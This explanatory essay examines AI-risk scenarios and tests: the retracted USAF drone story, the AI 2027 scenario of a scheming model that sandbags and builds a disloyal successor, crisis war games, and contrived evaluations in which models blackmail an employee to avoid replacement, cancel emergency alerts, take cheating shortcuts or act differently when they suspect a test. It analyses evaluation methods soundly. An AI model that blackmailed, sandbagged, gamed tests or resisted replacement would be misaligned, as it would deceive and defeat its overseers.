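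Snippets of the report spread on Twitter, and news sites followed on 1 June. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. Mehul Reuben Das (2023) covered the story for the Indian site Firstpost in *Rogue Weapon*, and TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* covered it for readers interested in computer hardware. The table compares their wording but does not show a strict chain of retelling, since several writers probably worked from the society's report or from one another's articles.

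| Version | Description of the event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's correction | A hypothetical "thought experiment" | |
| Robinson and Bridgewater | "One simulated test" | An imagined case became a reported result |
| Tweet quoted by Full Fact | "The Air Force trained an AI drone" | The text omitted the simulation, though an attached screenshot mentioned it |
| Vice, first headline | "Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test" | "Simulated" survived, but "Kills" had no quotation marks |
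| Das, headline | Drone "goes berserk" and "attacks and kills" its operator | The headline omitted the simulation |
| TweakTown, headline | "Kills US military official during training exercise" | The simulation became an exercise and the imaginary operator an official |

Most of these articles mentioned a simulation in the text, so a careful reader would not have believed that anybody had died. Someone who saw only the last two headlines might well have believed it. Das's article added that if the drone had carried live ammunition, its moves would have killed the operator, which suggests a real aircraft flying near a real person. The society's report does not mention ammunition.

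The Air Force firmly denied that the test had happened, but the rest of its response was muddled. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that the Air Force had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's comments "were meant to be anecdotal", a word Defense One repeated in its headline, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The word was an odd choice, because an anecdote is usually a story about something that happened. Stefanek also said that people had taken the comments out of context, but the misleading words were Hamilton's own and the published context made them no clearer.

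### Whether the correction travelled

Journalists corrected the story quickly. Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" at 8:37 p.m. on 1 June, added the Air Force's denial just before 1 a.m. on 2 June, and had Hamilton's correction by 7:30 a.m. Many other articles carried the denial by the end of 2 June.

Headlines changed less than articles did. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) includes the denial in its text but not in its headline. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* gives the denial and Hamilton's correction in its text, but its headline still attributes the claim to the Air Force, which denied it. TweakTown's headline was still in place in May 2026.

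Pictures and videos were harder to correct, because correcting an article doesn't change screenshots of it. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) found Vice's first headline still circulating on Instagram on 6 June. In *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, Loreben Tuquero (2023) rated as false an Instagram video's claim that the drone "had a mind of its own". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) had quoted the society's report on his blog, and he put the correction inside the quotation, where anyone who copied the passage would probably copy it too.

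Nobody appears to have counted how many people saw the correction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the quick retractions helped but that "the damage was done". He thought people who already distrusted the military's use of AI would ignore the retraction and say the incident could have happened anyway. Some did treat the denial as suspicious. One comment in Improve the News' *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator* accuses the Air Force of trying to "blur the lines" of the story.

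A little doubt is reasonable, since The War Zone pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation at one of its bases. But Hamilton worked at the base in question and was the only known source for the test, so nothing supported the story after he withdrew it.

### Two kinds of mistake

People who misunderstand Bostrom's paperclip story get its point wrong, but hardly anyone thinks the events happened. Many people who misunderstood Hamilton's drone story wrongly believed it had happened, although they roughly understood its point, that a system trained to earn points may remove whoever stands in its way.

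Vice's article contains both mistakes. Its first version reported the drone's attack as the result of a test, and even the corrected version describes Bostrom's AI as having been "instructed" to make paperclips. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* wrongly implied that the paperclip problem had happened before by writing that it "strikes again".

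The mistake about the drone was easier to correct than misreadings of the paperclip maximizer. Whether the Air Force ran a test is a question of fact, and Hamilton had the authority to answer it in one sentence. Nobody has the same authority to settle what the paperclip story means, since Bostrom published two versions with different causes, Yudkowsky remembers a third lesson, and the misreadings contain some truth.

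But a false report can do more harm than a muddled illustration, because people take it as evidence of something that never happened. Anyone who heard that a simulated drone had killed its operator had good reason to worry more about armed AI. After the correction, they should have returned to the level of worry that the argument alone supported. Some probably rejected the argument too, as people do when they dismiss a preparedness campaign because zombies aren't real.

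Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". Shanahan said it could not have happened the way Hamilton described, partly because the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons before using them. They may have been thinking of different things, since a carelessly scored simulation could plausibly produce such a drone, but a weapon in service should have other protections. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer, told the BBC that designers always include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can cut off the first if it behaves strangely.

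Hamilton's remark still understates the value of experiments. Reasoning can show that the scoring rewards an attack on the operator, but experiments are needed to find out how often a drone would discover that, whether a penalty would lead it to attack the tower instead, and whether Wright's second computer would stop it in time.

Starting Hamilton's story with the word "imagine" would probably have prevented most of the confusion. Anyone telling the paperclip story needs to add more, explaining how the machine came to have that goal and that its makers had asked for something else.

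## AI 2027 and rehearsals of AI crises

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published online on 3 April 2025, explains how an invented series of AI models came to have their goals, which Bostrom never explained for his paperclip machine. It also describes who builds the models, when, and how governments react. In one ending AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other people stay in control.

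Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The *AI 2027* website gives the team's goal as "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, in which he got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Still, the team included many details in the new story that they knew were unlikely to come true.

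### The story

The story covers several months at a time until the end of 2026, then goes month by month through 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI models to speed up its own research, and China steals one of them. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Each improved AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, and by December the company has a superintelligence.

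The trouble starts with Agent-4, a model that OpenBrain rewards mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks. The company also tries to reward honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable statements it can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects.

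In AI 2027, researchers at OpenBrain add random noise to copies of the AI model Agent-4, and the copies get better at some safety research. This makes the researchers suspect that the original model was doing the work badly on purpose. Someone leaks their memo about this to the press. A committee of company managers and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

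In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The successor wins officials' trust with excellent advice, makes a deal with an equally disloyal Chinese AI, and directs the construction of robots and factories until it no longer needs people. It then kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its short lead to switch to a safer design, and the design happens to work.

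### Forecast, guess and invention

The writers were more confident in some parts of this than in others. The table uses their website and AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview.

| Part of the story | How the writers regard it |
|---|---|
| AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade | A prediction |
| Progress up to the end of 2026 | A forecast based on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
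| AI develops goals of its own, and governments get involved | What they thought most likely |
| AI goes from matching research engineers to surpassing people at everything in 2027 | Roughly their median guess, though it could happen about five times faster or slower |
| The AI's exact goals | One hypothesis, which Lifland recalls giving a 10% or 20% chance |
| AI that has escaped human control kills everyone | Lifland puts this below 50%, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% |
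| Two years pass between superintelligence and the killing | No strong view |
| OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent | Invented to avoid singling out real companies |

The row about killing everyone is the most surprising, since that is probably what most people remember. Lifland thinks such an AI might spare humanity even if it cared about people only slightly, because it would give up very little by doing so. So someone who finds the biological weapon far-fetched but expects people to lose control of AI agrees with much of what the writers assert.

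AI 2027 also leaves out superhuman persuasion, a detail that might have lost readers' trust. Some people who worry about superintelligence expect it to be able to talk anyone into anything. The AI Futures Project says in a note within the story that its writers aren't sure of this, so their AI relies on ordinary lobbying and office politics. They add that the plot would still work if the AI were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist, so doubting superhuman persuasion is no reason to reject the story.

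Several such notes appear next to the passages they qualify, but people who hear the story from a friend or watch a video about it may never see them.

### Why they chose so much detail

Lifland accepts that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, as the conjunction rule implies. The team thought the detail was worth the lower probability. Detail gives critics a specific step to reject, lets people check years later who was right, and makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. It also forced the writers to consider questions they might have skipped.

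A realistic story needs some surprises, even though each one is improbable and gives critics something to mock. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step will never include it, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, there is a 63% chance of at least one such event (1 − 0.97³³). Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

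The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the slowdown ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were, and partly to work out what success would require. They tried to write a version in which the world paused long enough to make AI safe with a comfortable margin, but none of their attempts had international politics that seemed believable. The published slowdown depends on a good deal of luck, and they state that it is not a recommendation.

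### The exercises behind the story

*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. Players have included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The designers start there because they consider it the last point they can predict with much confidence.

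Most games end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. These results are poor evidence of what will happen, because they depend on the starting position the designers chose. The same people wrote the story and ran the games, so any agreement between the two adds little support to either. The games were more useful for finding moves the writers had overlooked. The AI Futures Project reports that many players also found the games helpful, but does not say whether any later made a different decision at work.

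### The critique of the timeline model

The group published several forecasts alongside the story, including one for when AI would surpass human programmers. That forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning for a date already in the story. Lifland says they finished it late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model. Part of the model extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length had been doubling every few months. The modellers gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Titotal objected that they gave little evidence for this assumption, even though it largely determined the result.

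In a simplified example of the problem, the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total time, 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months, never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings it includes, so AI would be able to complete tasks of any length within five years, whatever it can do today. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of 256 hours, or about six working weeks.

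| Longest task AI can do now | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes six months | Time if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8 | 48 months | 34 months |
| About one second | 20 | 120 months | 53 months |

The weaker AI starts with tasks some 4,000 times shorter. It arrives six years later if task length doubles at a steady rate, but only about a year and a half later if the doubling accelerates. Evidence about what AI can do today therefore has little effect on a forecast that assumes accelerating doubling.

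The assumption could be right, because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, and the same might be true of AI. But whether progress accelerates in this way is one of the main things a forecaster needs to find out, so building the assumption into a model requires good evidence.

Lifland told AXRP that some of the criticisms were right and that the team had changed the model in response, but he thought titotal was too dismissive of this sort of forecasting. Because the story's date came before the model, errors in the model don't show that the date was wrong, but they leave readers with less reason to believe it.

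### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later after publication, then earlier again. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better than top experts at practically all intellectual work. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

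| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Even chance of reaching it by |
|---|---|---|
| When he began the story, early 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| Publication, April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates but said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Lifland's own dates were later throughout. Around the start of 2026, he put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%.

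A larger change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the story had predicted it would five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Some people were not persuaded, and Mowshowitz (2026) gives them a section in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions.

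### Scoring the story

Several of the story's predictions for 2025 were specific enough to check. The table comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard test of programming by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
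| A leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The leading American companies were within about two months of one another |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and the better ones are expensive | Broadly correct |

Overall, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the story's pace. They first combined predictions on the same subject so that the many about computing power would not dominate the average. Counting every prediction equally instead gives an average of 75%. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their own estimate to about 75%.

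One result also depended on correcting an error in a graph the group had published of its timeline model. Progress in the length of programming tasks was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a central path from the model. Forecasters who grade their own work could easily pick the more favorable comparison, so it helps that Lifland and Kokotajlo published both.

An outsider's assessment from spring 2026 had fairly similar results. *AI 2027 tracker*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. It rates the other 22 as still emerging or impossible to test.

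Nearly all the AI 2027 predictions scored so far come from the part of the scenario its writers considered best grounded. Accurate forecasts of revenue and programming ability are a reason to take the writers' sense of how fast AI will progress more seriously, but they provide almost no evidence about what goals Agent-4 would have or whether officials would vote to keep using it. The slower-than-predicted progress in 2025 was not evidence against those parts of the scenario either.

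### The year in the title

AI 2027 reached important readers. Vice President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read it, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. Lifland had expected much less attention, but he was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the group offered $2,500 for them. The detail was supposed to make the story easier to argue with, but most readers evidently preferred to discuss it in general terms or argue about the date.

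Lifland thinks the title contributed to this. He told AXRP that it made more people focus on timing than he had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the writers' median. Most of the writers considered 2027 close to the single most likely year for AGI but thought it would probably take longer, which is possible when a forecast peaks in 2027 and has a long tail of later years. They added an explanation to the website in November 2025, and in January 2026 they published a further post to correct misunderstandings about how their forecasts had changed.

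Nobody appears to have surveyed readers, so it is hard to tell how many judged the whole story by its date. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the story both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that reveals the beliefs of people in the AI industry.

The date in *AI 2027* is part of its claim, whereas the date in the monkeypox exercise was incidental. *AI 2027* claimed that superintelligence could come soon, and a government that has two years to prepare needs a different plan from one that has ten. Criticism of the date is therefore fair criticism of part of the claim. But whether training can produce an AI like Agent-4 is a separate question, and the answer would matter just as much in 2035. In July 2026 its writers published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how the world might manage AI more safely.

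### A story meant only as an illustration

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put much less weight on the details of their scenario. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI made by a fictional company. Sable secretly copies itself onto other computers, recruits human helpers, and spreads a disease that causes cancer. Desperate people then give AI more computing power to search for treatments, and in the end nobody survives.

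Yudkowsky and Soares present this scenario as one of many routes to an outcome they consider very likely. They compare it to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can be confident that you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar comparison about the later parts of AI 2027, but they decided to write out the moves anyway because stopping at "the AI finds a way to win" would have lost much of the project's value.

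The chess comparison is only partly convincing. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and we know the stronger one usually wins because people have played millions of games. A superintelligence would start with no army or factories, and nobody has watched one compete with humanity. The comparison gives a good reason not to demand a prediction of the AI's exact moves, but it does not show that the AI would get into a winning position.

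Several reviewers still criticised the story. Clara Collier in *Asterisk* magazine and Scott Alexander on his blog objected to how suddenly AI becomes so powerful in it. This is a better objection than a complaint about the disease, which Yudkowsky and Soares could replace with an attack on power stations without changing their argument. The speed does affect their argument, because if AI improves gradually, people can study weaker models, find out how they fail and correct some of the problems before a model is strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods which work on a weak AI may fail on the first one that could take over, and there would be no second attempt. The disagreement is about how much people can learn from weaker models, and changing Sable's story would not settle it.

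### Games about an AI race

Readers of AI 2027 can only read about the committee's vote, while players in a game have to make such decisions themselves without knowing the outcome. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop advanced AI.

Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) published lessons from 43 games played over four years. Racing tended to make the situation less stable, and avoiding disaster usually required rivals to cooperate. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity was important because a lead means little if a competitor can steal it. An unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game.

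The evidence for these lessons is mainly what the facilitators observed. They have seen far more games than any one player, so they are well placed to notice patterns, but some patterns may come from the rules. If the rules reward speed and make safety research require a lot of resources, racing will look dangerous every time, however sensible the players are. The designers could test this by changing one rule at a time, for example by making theft much harder, and checking which lessons still hold. The lessons also concern what happens inside the game, so to show that playing improves real decisions, somebody would have to study the decisions players make when they return to their jobs.

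### Rehearsing the crisis itself

RAND, whose researchers ran the public health exercises of the 2000s, has more recently designed games about AI emergencies. In one, called Robot Insurgency, players act as the American president's senior advisers during a wave of cyberattacks. At first they do not know whether a foreign government, a criminal group or an AI acting alone is responsible. RAND reported that players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. It recommended that the government get better at analysing such attacks quickly, make essential services more robust, and prepare ways to talk to other countries in a crisis.

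These findings are useful even if no AI ever rebels, because a government would also need to identify the attacker after an ordinary cyberattack. They are also easy to follow up, since an official can check whether an agency has the staff to investigate an attack within a day, just as health departments could check whether they had a list of doctors to call. However, making a recommendation doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Hurricane Pam's planners knew they needed buses more than a year before Katrina.

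Members of Congress had a similar experience in July 2026, in an exercise hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that they discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Including them was an improvement on the original Pam exercise, which had no elected politicians. The article was published that month, too early to show whether the game had influenced any later vote or budget, which would be the best evidence that it had worked.

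*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 9 October 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

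OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI can rehearse for an event without expecting it, but the public will find that harder to accept when Curi also reports that many leading researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable.

The planning that Axios describes is largely about politics. Executives are considering how the public would react, whether Congress would try to shut AI down, and which laws politicians would turn to. Curi writes that the work is mainly a rush to educate members of Congress. Companies have good reason to do this, since lawmakers who first learn about AI during a blackout may write poor laws. But educating Congress also serves the companies' interests, and it would not restore power and might not help them stop a disaster any faster.

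Neither company has published what its exercises found or changed. They could measure some of this without revealing anything sensitive. Before an exercise, a company could run an unannounced drill and time how long staff take to find and switch off every running copy of an AI agent. It could repeat the drill six months later with staff who had not attended the exercise, since the manager who did attend may be unavailable when a real agent escapes control.

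## The blackmail test and other contrived tests of AI models

AI companies use human players when they rehearse for a runaway agent. Researchers also put AI models into invented emergencies to see how they act. In the best-known of these tests, a model read in a company's emails that an employee was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model usually threatened to expose him.

### Why testers invent situations

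Testers could instead watch what models do in ordinary use, which works well for common faults. But if a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, they would have to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models will misbehave after release. That is enough to find a one-in-100,000 fault, but probably not one that occurs once in ten million conversations. The sample also leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence of what models do when they can act on a company's computers.

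Waiting for a dangerous fault to appear also means that the first example may hurt somebody. And some of the situations that worry researchers hardly exist yet. Souly, Kirk and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), they tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. They point out that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so testers have to simulate the job.

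### The invented company

Anthropic first described the blackmail scenario in May 2025, in the safety report for its model Claude Opus 4. The next month, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the test to 16 models from several companies.

The model's job was to monitor an invented company's email. Wolf (2025), in *When AI Agents Turn Rogue*, adds that the model's goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness and that it could send messages without anyone's approval. The emails revealed the affair and the plan to replace the model. Nobody told it to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had put both the threat and the means of resisting it in the emails.

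The researchers had also removed most of the models' other options. A human employee in this position might appeal to a manager or ask for a delay. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the researchers acknowledged they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Her Fortune article gives the blackmail rates for five models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it blackmailed |
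|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The 79% rate that Nolan calls the lowest was the lowest only among these five models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

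Lynch and colleagues also tried a more extreme scenario, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. The researchers called this set-up "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to occur than the blackmail scenario.

### The claim and the headlines

The researchers argued that models which act on their own and have access to sensitive information may choose to do harm when something blocks their goals. Because models from different developers behaved similarly, the researchers thought the cause was probably not one company's training methods. They added that real workplaces offer more alternatives than the test did, which makes a model more likely to raise its concerns or find another solution.

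Willison remarks in a blog post that shares the study's title, *Agentic Misalignment*, that newspapers and websites had already given the earlier version a lot of attention. The headlines about the 16 models differed mainly in how much of the set-up they included. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* included the most important condition with the words "if Cornered". FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* included only the threat of shutdown, though the article explains that the scenarios were fictional.

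Unlike the killer drone test, this one took place, so a correction could not simply deny the story. A reader who saw only the second headline would know roughly what happened but misunderstand the conditions. The 96% is the share of runs of one scenario in which the model resorted to blackmail, and that scenario was written to leave it almost no acceptable option. To estimate how often models blackmail people at work, we would have to multiply that rate by the chance that a model meets such a situation. Suppose, for illustration, that one office agent in a million ever does. Then 0.96 agents in a million would blackmail somebody. If the test rate had been 48%, the result would be 0.48 in a million, which is about equally worrying. Nearly all the uncertainty lies in the one-in-a-million figure, which the study was not designed to measure.

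### Washoe, Nim and the missing controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), researchers at AISI criticised the blackmail study and much of the related work. They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The most famous success of that period came when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". Her trainers recorded the signs that impressed them, without working out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace also began as a believer, but when he documented every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

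Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4. The model supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and got him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by falsely claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing because the model could not.

Their second complaint is that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from testers, but the result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating frightening experiments with a harmless story. For example, a model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two. If it wavers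 just as much when told to prefer dessert A and also to prefer dessert B, the original result is evidence of how the model handles conflicting instructions, and little evidence that it is trying to survive.

A later war game shows how much one line of a scenario can matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. Earlier research had led them to expect nuclear war, but the models found ways to back down, even after one side received extra weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from the earlier ones in more than one way, so they don't claim to know the cause. They use the result to argue for games with proper controls.

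A third criticism of the blackmail study is that its scenario steered the model toward blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal, put the model under strong pressure and contained details that conveniently encouraged blackmail, as the study's own supplementary material acknowledges. They conclude that the result tells us "relatively little" about how prone models are to blackmail, because nobody knows what the models would have done in a less contrived situation.

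Testers can bias a scenario without meaning to. Souly and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the user and the computer system, and told it to look for bad behaviour. When given an ordinary task about improving a model's mathematics, this second model sometimes rewrote it as teaching the model to solve pupils' homework for them, and the model under test sometimes refused to help. A count of refusals would therefore have partly reflected the second model's rewriting of the task.

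The complaint about controls is less convincing for the blackmail study than for some of the others. Lynch and colleagues varied their scenario and found that either the threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to produce blackmail. Those versions changed the model's reasons for blackmail, but it would be at least as useful to change its alternatives to blackmail, by adding a sympathetic manager, then an ethics hotline, then permission to refuse the job, and recording when the blackmail stops.

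### What a contrived case can still show

Many researchers who write such scenarios accept that they are not measuring frequency. Summerfield and colleagues quote an earlier paper about a model that traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. Its writers treat the example as an "existence proof". A single case, like the paperclip story, can refute a general claim. The blackmail study refutes the claim that a model trained to refuse harmful requests will not choose blackmail unless someone asks for it. It does so with an observation, whereas Bostrom could only argue that his machine was possible.

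Car makers draw a similar distinction when they crash a car into a concrete block at a fixed speed. This artificial crash doesn't measure how often drivers hit things, but it shows what happens to the passengers when they do, provided that the block and the speed resemble a real accident in the ways that affect injuries.

A contrived test can also reveal a disposition, not just a capacity. A model has the capacity for blackmail if it can write a good blackmail letter when asked. If it turns to blackmail by itself while doing a different job, it also has a disposition to do so under those conditions, just as glass has a disposition to break when dropped. The model has this disposition even if those conditions never arise, which is a reason to keep it out of them.

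Summerfield and colleagues reply that a single episode may be a fluke. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out might be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of wrong calls would show which. This is a good objection to the TaskRabbit story, but not to a test in which a model blackmails in 96% of runs, which is a pattern. However, all those runs used nearly the same text, so they are strong evidence about one scenario but weak evidence about the range of situations in which a model would do something similar.

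They also argue that a capacity for harm is much less worrying if models are fully compliant, since people can then tell them what to do. Lynch and colleagues tested this by adding instructions against harmful behaviour, which made blackmail less common in their scenario but did not stop it.

Newer models do better on the published test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a replication of two of the scenarios. Every model clearly refused to leak secret files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space while they seemed to be heading for a refusal. Developers may have made their models more trustworthy, but the models may also have learned to recognize the blackmail scenario as a test, since it had been public for about a year and had appeared in many articles. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder, less well-known scenarios.

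### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness was already a problem in the original study. In one version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

With a gap that large, the overall blackmail rate depends heavily on how convincing the scenario is. If the model had recognized the scenario as fake in nine runs out of ten, it would have blackmailed in about 11% of all runs (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%). If it had done so in only one run out of ten, the rate would have been about 50%. Two teams could test the same model and publish very different accounts of its character only because one team wrote more convincing emails.

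The comparison does not prove that the model's belief caused the difference, since the researchers sorted the runs by its stated belief. Something else in its reasoning, such as how closely it examined the emails, could have affected both its conclusion and its choice. Both rates are well below the 96% in the main experiment, which suggests that the question changed what the model did. The same problem arose in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of how models respond to instructions to cover up crimes. Its researchers added a sentence asking models to state whether they were in a test, and some models treated the sentence as a sign that they were.

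An experiment from November 2026 avoids the first of these problems by telling the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the task began with a line explaining that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and these results come from one task. On a different task, which had not been built as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

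In these two cases awareness made the model look better than it was, but it could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that recognises a story as fiction may play the villain because that role seems to fit the story, much as an actor would. Summerfield and colleagues make this comparison and add that an actor's role does not predict how he behaves offstage. An unrealistic test is therefore hard to interpret whatever the result.

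| | The model behaves well | The model behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| It says it may be in a test | It may behave worse in real use | It may be playing a part |
| It says nothing about a test | Reassuring, unless it noticed and did not say so | Worrying, at least for similar situations |

Testers disagree in practice about the top left-hand box. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests, but they differ over whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the test.

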